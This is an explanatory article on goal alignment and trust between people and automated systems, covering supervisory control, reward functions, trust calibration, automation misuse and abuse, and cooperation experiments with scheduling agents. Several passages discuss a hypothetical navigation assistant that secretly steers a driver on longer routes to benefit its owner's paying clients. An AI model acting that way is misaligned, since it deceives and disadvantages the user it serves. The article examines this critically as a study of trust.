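# Goal alignment between people and automated systems: definitions, trust and design

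## Operators, automation and trust

Automation is a machine or program that carries out a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. Examples include autopilots, factory controllers, alerts that warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read scans, answer questions or plan routes. The operator is the person who uses or supervises such a system, whether a pilot at work or a shopper with a phone. A goal is an outcome that a person wants or that a system's choices tend towards. Goal alignment is how closely the system's goals match those of the people concerned. Researchers disagree about which goals should count and how to measure the match.

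Most of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems. Its researchers have worked for decades on the narrower problem of when an operator should leave a task to a machine.

### Supervisory control

Cruise control in a car is an example of what engineers call supervisory control. The driver sets a speed of 100 kilometres an hour, and the controller measures the car's actual speed and opens or closes the throttle to reduce the difference. The driver no longer works the accelerator, but she still watches the road and the speedometer, and she brakes when a lorry pulls in ahead.

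The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A driver using cruise control on the motorway does all six. The driver decides that a steady speed suits the road, enters the number, watches the result, works out why the car is gaining speed downhill, touches the brake, and remembers the hill next time. According to the glossary in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the human operator determines the goals of the overall system, just as the driver alone chooses the speed of 100 here.

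AI advice often follows the same supervisory pattern. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this happens when a program puts forward a single recommendation and the user can only accept or reject it. They add that the program then effectively makes the choice. The user therefore has a smaller role than the driver.

Supervisory control has shaped what researchers measure. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee write in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that earlier studies of trust presumed this arrangement and usually scored people on signal detection, or how well they told real signals from false ones. Because these studies assumed that the operator set the goal, few researchers had reason to ask whose goal the machine pursued. That assumption fails when a system also serves a fleet, a platform or an advertiser.

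### A goal written as a number

Cruise control needs only one target, but a program that drives the whole car has to make progress, avoid collisions, obey the law and keep its passengers from getting carsick, and these aims conflict. Designers often deal with this by writing a reward function, a formula that expresses the goal as a numerical score for outcomes or actions. In reinforcement learning, a common method for training such programs, an algorithm adjusts the program over many trials so that its choices earn higher scores.

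The weights that designers give to outcomes can determine how a driving program behaves, even when no rule covers the situation. In an invented example, overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road saves time worth 3 points but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, which has a penalty of 1,000 points. The expected penalty is 1 point, so overtaking has a net value of 2 points and a program that maximises the score will overtake. If the collision penalty is raised to 10,000 points, the expected penalty becomes 10 points and the same program waits behind the cyclist.

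Writing the formula therefore amounts to specifying the problem, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that introductory texts give this step too little attention. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a formula for driving is hard to write because it has to combine several objectives and resolve their conflicts, and the right balance depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road. Poorly defined terms can produce unsafe driving. The review applies the same warning to systems that engineers build from separate modules without reinforcement learning, since those also contain objective functions.

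### Trust and reliance

One analysis collected more than 300 definitions of trust from psychology, sociology and economics, according to Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*. The usual reference for automation is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a machine or another person.

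Lee and See deliberately include the individual's goals in that definition. They describe trust as goal-oriented and add that the question of trust arises only when the person depends on the agent for something that bears on those goals. The need for trust also depends on uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who can check every output without effort or expense, or who loses nothing when the output is wrong, has little need of trust.

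Lee and See define trust as an attitude and distinguish it from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on the automation's output or leaving a task to it. They draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. How often people follow a machine is therefore an imperfect measure of how much they trust it.

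Self-confidence is one reason for the gap. In a model by Gao and Lee that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, an operator's preference for automatic over manual control equals their trust in the automation minus their confidence in their own skill. If both are rated out of ten, an operator with trust of 7 and self-confidence of 5 prefers automatic control, while a colleague with the same trust but self-confidence of 9 prefers manual control.

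An earlier model tracks how trust itself changes. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rate their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. They modelled trust on trial $t$ as

$$T(t)=\phi_1T(t-1)+A_1[P(t)+\phi_2P(t-1)]+A_2[F(t)+\phi_3F(t-1)]+a(t)$$

where $T$ is trust, $P$ is the plant's performance (output divided by input), $F$ marks whether a fault occurred, and $a$ is random noise. The weights $A_1$ and $A_2$ set how strongly performance and faults matter, and the $\phi$ terms set how far the previous trial still counts. Trust in this model has a memory, so a fault can depress it after the plant has recovered. Apart from noise, though, everything on the right-hand side is either earlier trust or a record of how well the plant ran. No term represents what the controller was for, and in that laboratory none was needed.

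### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See name three grounds on which an operator may trust automation: its performance (what it achieves), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it).

Doctors can have different reasons to trust a hospital program that warns them about dangerous drug combinations. One doctor trusts its performance because it has caught nearly every such combination over the past year. Another trusts its process because she has read the rules and knows that it checks each prescription against a table of known interactions. A third knows little about its performance or process, but trusts its purpose because he knows that the hospital installed it to protect patients rather than to steer prescriptions towards a particular manufacturer.

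The three grounds correspond to qualities that people look for in one another: ability, integrity and benevolence. In the account that Lee and See follow, benevolence is the extent to which the other party's motives agree with one's own. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) accepts that ability translates reasonably well into functionality and reliability, but finds that benevolence and integrity do not fit software easily, because software is not an agent. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, but argue that it embodies the intentions of its designers, because they design it for a purpose.

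This reply is sensible, but it leaves purpose with two meanings. Lee and See first define it as the degree to which the operator is using the automation as its designers intended, and then connect it with a favourable attitude towards the person who trusts. But an operator may use a product exactly as its designers intended even if they designed it to benefit somebody else.

Operators rarely have direct evidence on all three grounds, so they infer one from another. A long run of good results suggests a sound mechanism, and a sound mechanism suggests a decent intention behind it. The inference can also start from purpose. Lee and See report that when experimenters gave operators a written description of what the automation was for, the operators began with high trust in its purpose before they had seen much of its performance. Lee and See also argue that trust founded on an understanding of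 motives is less fragile than trust founded on reliability alone. They draw here on research about couples, which applies to machines only by analogy.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

An operator's safety depends on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, so more trust is not always better. Wong and colleagues plot the system's actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and the user's perception of it on the vertical, both from 0 to 1. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A user who perceives a trustworthiness of 0.9 in a system whose actual value is 0.6 overtrusts it. If the values were reversed, the user would undertrust it.

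Trusting automation too much or too little encourages errors in how people rely on it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two main errors misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance. Abuse can lead operators to either misuse or disuse automation.

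False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also sounds in 5 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 checks, it will sound about 50 times for nothing and about once for a real fault. Although it misses few faults, an operator who has answered it 50 times in vain will probably begin to ignore it. Wong and colleagues note that hospital clinicians override many medication warnings, and researchers have linked this to higher risks of prescribing errors and harm to patients.

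A person's trust in a system can be right on average but poorly calibrated to particular situations. Suppose a driver-assistance camera identifies obstacles correctly 95 percent of the time by day and 65 percent by night, and a driver who drives equally by day and by night assumes it is right 80 percent of the time. Her estimate matches the camera's average accuracy, but it is too low by day and too high by night. Lee and See would call this low specificity, because her trust does not follow changes in what the camera can do. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) concludes that an intervention has to help people recognise situations of high and low reliability, and that changing their average level of trust is not enough.

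People also adjust their trust to the stakes. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online in the German-speaking countries about how a chatbot's plausible falsehoods had affected their trust. One respondent trusted the answers completely where an error would be acceptable, and 70 to 80 percent where the answer had to be right. This respondent's trust varied with how much an error would matter, and nothing in the reply implies that the chatbot was more accurate on trivial questions.

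Judging whether trust is calibrated also requires a good standard to compare it against. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system that compares users' trust with an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness while they work, based its starting estimate on general capability instead of capability at the task. It classed all 15 sessions as undertrust before any conversation with the machine began. Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who asks a program for advice at a fork in the trail. The program correctly tells her that the left path is shorter and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and when a storm breaks she slips and injures her head. Her trust in the program's answer was well calibrated, but nobody had asked whether she needed the shortest path.

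### Two uses of the word "align"

Some authors use the word "alignment" to describe calibration, which can cause confusion. Ryser and colleagues describe Lee and See's model as proposing that trust should "align" with a system's capabilities and limitations. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* treats overtrust and undertrust as forms of "misalignment", and *CRiDiT* lists "Human-Machine Trust Alignment" among its requirements. All three mean calibration, which concerns whether a person's trust matches a machine's ability, whereas goal alignment concerns whether the system's choices promote what people want. Benk and Sokol, who write directly about human-AI alignment, decline to treat trust calibration as a form of it.

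In a last, imaginary case, a navigation assistant perfectly predicts the travel time on every road at every minute of the day. A driver asks it for a route home from work. She doesn't know that it chooses routes to benefit someone else. It predicts a 34-minute drive, and she gets home in 34 minutes, but another route would have taken 27. Should she trust the assistant?

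## The assumption that operator and machine share a goal

The driver wants to get home quickly, and she can rely on the assistant's predictions but not on its choice of route. Her trust in it could still be perfectly calibrated, because calibration compares trust only with the machine's capabilities. But trust as Lee and See define it depends on her goal. The two definitions agree as long as the machine's capabilities serve the person who relies on it.

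Most research on automation has assumed, often without saying so, that the operator and the automation pursue the same outcome. Researchers seldom argued for this shared-goal assumption. It followed from the questions they asked, and it was usually true of the machines they studied.

### How the assumption entered the research

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Designers use such lists for function allocation, which means dividing a job into functions and assigning each to the person or machine that performs it better. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank added a ten-level scale from full human control to full computer autonomy.

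Both schemes concern who should do the work and take its purpose as settled. In an imaginary radar room, a computer can update the positions of 40 aircraft every few seconds, so the designers give it the tracking. The controller still decides which of two aircraft low on fuel should land first. The designers have no reason to ask whether the computer and the controller share a goal, because they took every function on their list from one job. In the National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), an expert committee finds this approach still prevalent where AI has a narrow, well-defined role, and accepts that reliance may be sensible to measure there.

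Laboratory experiments also assumed a single goal. Lee and Moray's juice plant had one measure of success, whether the operator or the automation controlled the pumps. Lee and See describe a later experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. They could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or, in another condition, to what they believed was a second operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants who thought that others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand over to the supposed colleague, but this belief had no such effect when they knew the partner was a machine. Participants evidently thought a colleague could have opinions about them, and the experiment produced this difference without giving the colleague a different aim.

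A single standard of success determines which choices count as errors. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports that operators often misuse or disuse automated aids. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes this partly to operators misjudging the utility of automatic and manual control. On this account, an operator who mistakenly rejects the more useful option has misused or disused the automation.

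Whether an operator should rely on a more accurate aid can depend on how errors are scored. Suppose an inspector classifies 80 of every 100 machine parts correctly by eye, and an automated aid classifies 90 correctly. If every correct classification earns one point, she loses 10 points by ignoring the aid, and a researcher would record disuse. But suppose the company selling the parts also supplied the aid and set it to pass doubtful ones. All 10 of its errors are cracked parts that it passes, while all 20 of hers are sound parts that she rejects. If her employer loses 5 points for each cracked part passed and 1 for each sound part rejected, the aid's errors lose 50 points and hers lose 20, so she is right to ignore the aid even though it is more accurate.

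The assumption of a common goal also came from research on teams. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Processes and Effectiveness* (2022) adopts a 1992 definition of a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and come together to address a particular goal. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues point out in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* that much of the work on making automation a "team player" starts from what makes a good member of a human team. A researcher who calls the machine a teammate therefore assumes that it shares the team's goal. The National Academies committee, however, says that effective teammates may have different individual goals if these do not conflict, and admits that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear".

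### The argument behind the assumption

The assumption supports an argument that can be written in three lines:

1. The designers built the machine for the operator's task.
2. The operator has adopted the goal of that task.
3. Therefore only the machine's competence is in doubt, and the operator should rely on it as far as it is reliable.

The assumption that operator and machine share a goal is close to true in a cockpit. Designers build autopilots for the pilot's task. She enters the altitude, and the autopilot holds it, which she would otherwise do by hand. She has also adopted the goal of flying safely, since she trained to do it, her employer pays her to do it, and she is on board. The operator of a chemical plant is in much the same position, since the company that bought the controller also pays her wages, and she works close enough to the reactor to be hurt if it fails.

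Institutions help keep the operator's and machine's goals aligned. Lee and See note that trust tends to matter less in stable organisations that run on procedures, because there is less uncertainty. They add that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of a particular engineer's ability. Similarly, before a pilot first switches on an autopilot, other people have decided what it is for and checked that it does it.

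Many cockpit failures also fit the argument. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The crew may notice the trouble only when the automation is near the limit of what it can correct, and then take over too late or unprepared. The crew and the autopilot have the same goal throughout, which is to keep the aircraft level, but the crew doesn't know how hard the autopilot is working, which a better display could show.

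Even here the goals can differ a little. When the airline has set the flight computer to save fuel, a captain who is running late may want to fly faster than the computer's target speed. She can see the speed and change it, so the difference does little harm.

The conclusion is too strong even where both premises hold, because reliability is only part of what an operator should consider. The National Academies committee quotes Chiou and Lee as saying that a person may do well to rely on a machine that performs worse than she would, because this frees her attention for something more important. A pilot who can hold a heading more exactly than an old autopilot may still switch the autopilot on while she looks for another airport. Chiou and Lee also argue that calibration stops mattering when person and machine perform very similarly across cases. If both miss the same faults, the operator gains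 nothing by knowing when to prefer her own judgement.

### Automation that managers impose

The argument also assumes that the operator can decide whether to rely on the machine. Parasuraman and Riley define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, and misuse and disuse are an operator's errors in making that choice. Abuse happens earlier, when designers and managers decide what to automate. It tends to leave the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, which reverses the first premise.

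The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) describes an example of this on the Washington metro. In November 1995, before the collision, the superintendent of the control centre had issued a notice barring controllers from authorising manual driving except in emergencies. In bad weather they were to adjust the automatic system's settings for acceleration and top speed instead.

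Snow began on the evening of 6 January 1996, and soon after ten o'clock the control centre started getting reports of trains sliding past their platforms. One of the two controllers on the line told investigators that he had asked the superintendent several times to let operators drive manually, and that the superintendent refused each time. At about 10:40 a train under automatic control failed to stop at Shady Grove, the last station on the line. It ran about 470 feet past the platform and hit an empty train. The crash killed the operator of the moving train, but its two passengers were unhurt.

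The NTSB placed the probable cause with the transit authority's management and board, who had made automatic operation standard in all weathers without fully understanding the system's design. They had also not let controllers and supervisors use their own experience and judgement on safety, and had failed to enforce a ban on parking standby trains on the track used by incoming ones. The controllers did not make the decision to use automatic operation, so whether they trusted it too much or too little is not the relevant question.

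The concept of abuse brings designers and managers into the analysis, but it is not a theory of conflicting goals. The NTSB's finding mentions no dispute about what the trains were for, and presumably everyone at the control centre wanted them to stop at the platform. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* likewise describes a mistake about how to reach an accepted goal. Designers automate to increase efficiency and safety by reducing human involvement, and are then disappointed because people's role becomes more important.

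Parasuraman and Riley's test for abuse is also about human performance, so it misses some conflicts. Suppose a delivery company gives its drivers scheduling software with clear displays, a sensible workload and few false alarms. The drivers make fewer mistakes and deliver more parcels, but lose most of their breaks. The company considered human performance carefully, so by this definition it has not abused automation, although the drivers have good reason to object.

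### The Basic Compact

Research on teamwork came closer to treating goals as something to agree on. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) rejects definitions of coordination that depend on a common goal, including one that Klein had published three years earlier. Drivers on a motorway coordinate even though they are heading for different places and share hardly any aim beyond staying unhurt. In such cases the only common goal may be to cooperate so that each party can pursue its own goals.

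The paper calls the agreement behind such cooperation the Basic Compact. It is usually tacit, and it commits the parties to support the joint activity and to keep their goals compatible to some degree. Typically somebody relaxes a short-term aim for the sake of a longer-term one, which may be shared, as in a relay team, or individual, as among drivers on a motorway. The parties have to keep renewing the agreement, and anyone who means to leave it must let the others know. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital, for example, might switch on his hazard lights to warn other drivers that he has become less predictable.

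Klein and Feltovich's group illustrate the Compact with a convoy of two cars, an example they adapt from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, but Alice does, and she lives nearby. If she agrees to lead him, she has to slow down, stay in her lane when she could weave through traffic, and pass up a shorter but more complicated route. If a friend arranges the convoy for them, Bob may not be sure that Alice has agreed. When she turns onto a series of side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and drive off on his own.

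The case of the go-between applies closely to machines. An operator never makes an agreement of this kind directly with an automated system. A designer, a purchaser and perhaps a manager make the arrangements, and the operator has to guess what they decided.

Klein, Woods and colleagues turned the idea into requirements for machines. An automated agent should be able to accept the joint goals, signal when it cannot fully take part, and negotiate goals when the situation changes. To negotiate, it has to make its current and potential goals known to the people concerned. They criticised planning software that took in a fixed set of goals and produced a supposedly complete plan, because it left no room for negotiation. In 2004 they judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the agreements that people make. At best, they expected machines to take part in a limited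 way, much as a young child or a novice does.

Conversational AI systems can now discuss a goal in ordinary language, which removes one of the obstacles that existed in 2004, but being able to discuss a goal does not commit a system to it. A route assistant may tell a driver that it is looking for the fastest way home, but she still has to find out whether its owner has set it to do that.

### The National Academies' doubts

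In 2022 the National Academies committee found that most of the literature on trust in teams, AI and automation "assumes a shared goal", and said that any such assumption in teaming deserves examination. The committee was thinking mainly of military operations that combine land, sea and air forces, where people and AI systems must make decisions quickly and across several agencies.

One of the committee's reasons is that circumstances change. Goals that matched when a team formed may diverge in a fast-moving, adversarial setting, and members may then have to replace their original aims. The committee also mentions concept drift, in which conditions come to differ from those an AI system was trained on. Suppose a hospital trains a program to shorten patients' stays because in ordinary years this frees beds without harming anyone. In an epidemic, early discharge sends infectious people home,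 so the program's unchanged goal no longer matches what the hospital wants.

Local goals can also conflict with strategic ones. A squadron leader can make some decisions on the ground, and new information may put her unit's goals in conflict with those of other units or the wider campaign. The hardest case the committee raises is a strategy that calls for sacrificing some people, and it says this dilemma seems central to trust in AI team members.

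Its remaining reason is that people may distrust a well-performing AI system because it acts on a wider range of information than they have. The committee writes that the conflict between the system's information and theirs results in "misaligned goals".

The committee presents several of these points as its own judgement and illustrates the danger with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The committee does not count how many studies make the assumption or how often goals diverge in practice. Its case is strongest on method, because an experiment that allows only one goal cannot show how people would respond to a machine with a different goal.

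### Three failures that look alike

The committee's point about information conflates having different goals with having different information. Suppose a squadron leader has orders to hold a bridge, and an AI system advises her to withdraw because it has information showing that the army no longer needs the bridge. Their goals are misaligned if we compare the system's goal with her goal of holding the bridge, but not if we compare it with her goal of helping to win the campaign. In the second case, she would probably accept the advice once she had the same information.

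The driver from the previous section can face the same difficulty when the assistant directs her along a back road and she would have taken the ring road. The screen shows her the same arrow whatever the reason for the route. The assistant may be less capable, with a map that lacks the ring road's new junction. It may have better information, because a lorry overturned on the ring road two minutes ago. Or it may have another goal, because a business on the back road pays the assistant's owner to send traffic past its door.

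Arriving home doesn't settle the question either. She knows how long the back road took, but not how long the ring road would have taken that evening.

The driver could learn more about why she and the navigation assistant disagree if they had the same information. She would choose the back road herself if she could see the overturned lorry, and the assistant would choose the ring road if its map included the junction. But if the assistant's owner is taking money for the detour, she and the assistant can have the same map and traffic reports and still favour different roads.

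Repeated trips give her weaker evidence, because a junction missing from the map would send her past the same business every evening, just as a deliberate detour would. Lee and See observe that people may attribute intentions to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech. A driver whose assistant talks to her may therefore suspect a motive when the map is only out of date.

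The diagnosis matters because each problem needs a different repair. A newer map helps when the machine is less capable than the driver, and a message about the lorry helps when the machine has better information than she does. Neither will bring her home sooner if someone has paid the program's owner to send her on a detour. More accurate traffic data could make things worse for her, because the program could then estimate how long a detour she will accept before she stops using it.

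## Coordination, cooperation and conflicting interests

The driver and the owner of the navigation assistant disagree about the route, but both benefit if the driver finds the assistant worth keeping. Psychologists and economists call this a mixed-motive situation, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

Figures for the assistant's accuracy don't measure what each side stands to gain. *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), a review first published online in 2021, includes those gains in its account of trust. John Lee, its second author, also wrote the 2004 review with See.

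### Trust between two parties

Lee and See described trust as one person's attitude towards an agent. Chiou and Lee start with a person and an automated agent that interact repeatedly. The two act in a "goal environment", meaning the shared or competing goals that affect their decisions. Trust changes with the outcome of each exchange.

Li (2023) describes the account's four parts in *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*. They can be illustrated by a person who schedules nurses at one hospital and shares them with a neighbouring hospital, where a program does the scheduling. The situation is the choices each scheduler has and their consequences. Here, each can lend a spare nurse or keep her. The signals, which Chiou and Lee call semiotics, are the information that passes between the two, such as a display of how many patients are waiting. The sequence is the order in which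 they act, which may be in turn or at the same time. The strategy is how each acts to keep the exchange going, for instance by lending a nurse before asking for one.

Chiou and Lee want designers to support this process of trusting instead of trying to raise or even calibrate trust. They suggest that the ability to resolve conflicting goals and responsivity, which is how well the automation adapts to the person and the situation, may each matter more than reliability. The suggestion rests on a review of published studies, and it applies less well to machines like cruise control, where there is nothing to negotiate. At the two hospitals, reliability is clearly not enough, because a program that never makes a scheduling error can still refuse every request for a nurse.

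Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026) make a similar argument about agentic systems, a newer kind of AI that carries out open-ended series of actions. They argue that a team cannot secure alignment by agreeing on a system's outputs, and has to keep renewing it as plans unfold and priorities shift. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, likewise object to methods that treat people's preferences as fixed.

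### Two tables

Chiou and Lee draw on interdependence theory to describe the situation precisely. The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed the theory to explain how people affect one another's experiences. A situation structure is a table that lists each party's choices and shows what each party gets from every combination of choices.

Suppose the two hospitals want to exchange a nurse for a surgeon, and a shuttle runs at eight and at nine. The exchange works only if both staff members take the same shuttle. In the table below, the first number in each cell is how many extra patients the scheduler's hospital can treat, and the second is the number for the program's hospital.

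| | Program picks 8:00 | Program picks 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scheduler picks 8:00** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Scheduler picks 9:00** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two people may need to choose the same hour for a joint task without caring which hour it is. This is a problem of coordination, which concerns the timing and arrangement of joint actions.

Now suppose that each hospital has to decide whether to lend its spare nurse when the other is busy.

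| | Program lends | Program keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Scheduler lends** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Scheduler keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the program lends its nurse, the scheduler's hospital treats 5 extra patients when she keeps hers and 3 when she lends. If the program keeps its nurse, her hospital treats 1 extra patient when she keeps hers and none when she lends. Keeping her nurse is better for her hospital either way, and the same reasoning applies to the program. If each considers only its own hospital's patients, both keep their nurses and each hospital treats 1 extra patient, although each could have treated 3 if both had lent.

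Game theorists call this arrangement the prisoner's dilemma. *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) uses a table of this type to represent cooperation, which means giving up some individual benefit for a joint goal when the two differ. Hospital units can face the same temptation even when no software is involved. Chiou cites research on how emergency departments deal with other units. It describes "defensive" strategies that protect one unit by restricting another. For example, a unit may borrow resources ahead of a rush without considering what the other unit needs.

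### What a single number hides

The obvious candidate for a single measure of how far two parties' goals agree is the correlation between their payoffs. It runs from 1, when the payoffs rise and fall exactly together, to −1, when one party's gain always goes with the other's loss. In the shuttle table, the correlation is 1.

In the lending table, the scheduler's payoffs across the four cells are 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the program's are 3, 5, 0 and 1. Both sets average 2.25. Multiplying each pair of deviations from that average and adding the results gives −10.25, while the squared deviations on each side add up to 14.75. The correlation is therefore

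$$r=\frac{-10.25}{14.75}\approx-0.69$$

Both hospitals do better when they both lend than when they both keep, but someone who knew only this number would probably take them for opponents and might not look for a joint gain.

The correlation also does not show which choices lead to which outcomes. Suppose a health authority sends its reserve nurses only to hospitals that lend, as a contract might require, and this swaps the two hospitals' payoffs when only one of them lends. The hospital that lends now treats 5 extra patients and the other treats none. Lending is now better for each hospital whatever the other does, so both lend and treat 3 extra patients each, without any sacrifice. The four pairs of payoffs are the same as before and the correlation is still −0.69, but there is no longer a dilemma. Any single score for a group's misalignment can leave out the same information.

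### Where calibration stops helping

In the shuttle case, the scheduler only needs to predict the program's choice accurately. If she knows that it will pick eight o'clock, she picks eight o'clock too, and both hospitals benefit.

A good forecast doesn't solve the lending problem. Suppose she has worked with the program for years, knows exactly how well it schedules, and can even predict whether it will lend. Whether she expects it to lend or keep, her hospital does better if she keeps her nurse. The hospitals therefore still end up with 1 extra patient each, even though her trust is perfectly calibrated.

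Repetition can change this. Chiou cites work by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton on tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other party's last move. If the program follows it over five exchanges, a scheduler who always lends gains 15 extra patients, while one who always keeps gains only 9, 5 from the first exchange and 1 from each of the other four. But a scheduler who knows that the fifth exchange is the last is again tempted to keep, because lending four times and then keeping gains 17.

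Repeated exchanges also give each party evidence about the other. The National Academies committee describes "strain tests", situations in which one party can help another only by giving something up. Passing such a test is known to strengthen trust. The program faces one whenever the scheduler asks for a nurse its own hospital could use. If both lend, the program's hospital treats 3 extra patients instead of the 5 it could have treated by keeping the nurse, and the scheduler has some evidence that her patients count in the program's decisions.

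She gets no such evidence by relying on a machine that gives up nothing when it helps her. A pilot who leaves the steering to an autopilot shows what she expects of it, but the autopilot gives up nothing by steering. The shuttle table doesn't provide a strain test either, because both hospitals do best by picking the same hour. Even passing a strain test is only partial evidence, since an owner could set a program to lend when little is at stake and to keep when a lot is.

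### Two hospitals in a laboratory

Chiou and Lee built a computer simulation of two hospitals for *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience* (2016). In the first experiment, 36 people scheduled patients and staff at one hospital while an automated agent ran the hospital next door. It tested whether people would share more with an agent that shared more with them.

According to Chiou's dissertation, each hospital started with three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, so a participant could fill all six treatment rooms only by borrowing all of the other hospital's nurses and some of its doctors or surgeons. Each trial lasted eight minutes. In the first experiment, patients arrived at the participant's hospital slowly in the first half of the trial and quickly in the second, while the agent's hospital was busier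 in the first half. Lending staff back and forth was therefore an obvious solution, although nobody told the participants this.

Each participant worked two trials with a more cooperative agent and two with a less cooperative one. The agents differed in how often they granted a request for available staff, which depended on how many patients they had waiting:

| Patients waiting at the agent's hospital | More cooperative agent | Less cooperative agent |
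|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3–4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 0% |

Before asking for staff, the more cooperative agent checked whether the participant had the kind it needed, while the less cooperative agent asked without checking.

Participants granted about 36 percent of requests from the more cooperative agent and 23 percent from the less cooperative one, excluding requests for staff they didn't have. The two hospitals together also treated slightly more patients when the agent was more cooperative, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

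The published paper concludes that people reciprocated the agents' behaviour, but they did so only up to a point. The more cooperative agent granted 54 percent of participants' requests and had 36 percent of its own granted, while the less cooperative agent granted 28 percent and had 23 percent granted. Participants therefore came closer to matching the less cooperative agent. They gave the more cooperative agent about 19 percent fewer staff than they received from it, which Chiou attributes partly to the higher standard it set. However, they did not exploit it by asking for more staff and refusing to give staff back.

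A second experiment, with another 36 people, put the participants' busy half first. They were slow to ask for help, and their requests peaked towards the end of the rush, after patients had piled up. They still granted the agent's requests, and again more often when the agent was more cooperative. Being busy seems to have made people worse at asking for staff, but no less willing to share their own.

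Other features of the design could explain some of these results. Each request from the agent covered the participant's controls until they answered it, and the less cooperative agent made more requests, so some refusals may have come from annoyance at the interruptions. The agents also kept no record of how participants had treated them, so a participant who lent generously could get better treatment only indirectly, by helping to keep the agent's queue short.

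The conflict of interest was mild too. The experimenters told participants to "treat as many patients as possible", showed them both hospitals' results after every trial, and arranged patient arrivals to keep conflict low. Participants who thought the instruction included patients at both hospitals had little reason to hoard staff. The experiment is good evidence that a machine's generosity affects how people treat it, but weaker evidence of how people act when the machine gains at their expense. Chiou suggests cooperation under conflicting goals as one topic for future research.

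Her dissertation also tests a version, with fifty participants, in which neither side could ask for staff and each could only give them unprompted. The two sides transferred more staff than in the earlier version, and their joint scores were higher. The two versions had different participants, but the comparison supports Chiou and Lee's view that the form of the exchange matters as well as the character of the agent.

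Other studies give people a stronger reason to be selfish. *Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams* describes an online game in which selfish actions earn a player more but drain a shared resource. Teams whose members started with aligned motives cooperated steadily, while trust and cooperation fluctuated more in misaligned teams. Communication helped by reducing players' uncertainty about a teammate's motives. *Understanding Human-AI Cooperation Through Game-Theory and Reinforcement Learning Models* reports that cooperation between people and learning programs depended on both the type of program and the game. It was higher in Hawk-Dove, a game in which both players do worst if neither backs down. This fits the games' payoffs, because a player in Hawk-Dove who expects the other to stand firm does better by giving way, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma never gains by cooperating.

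### Games with money and a common project

Li uses game theory to separate a machine's competence from its goals. The machine's goal can differ from a person's because the machine is programmed to pursue a collective result, while the person pursues an individual one. For example, connected cars may improve the flow of traffic by making someone's trip longer. The goals can also differ over time, because people often prefer a smaller benefit now to a larger one later.

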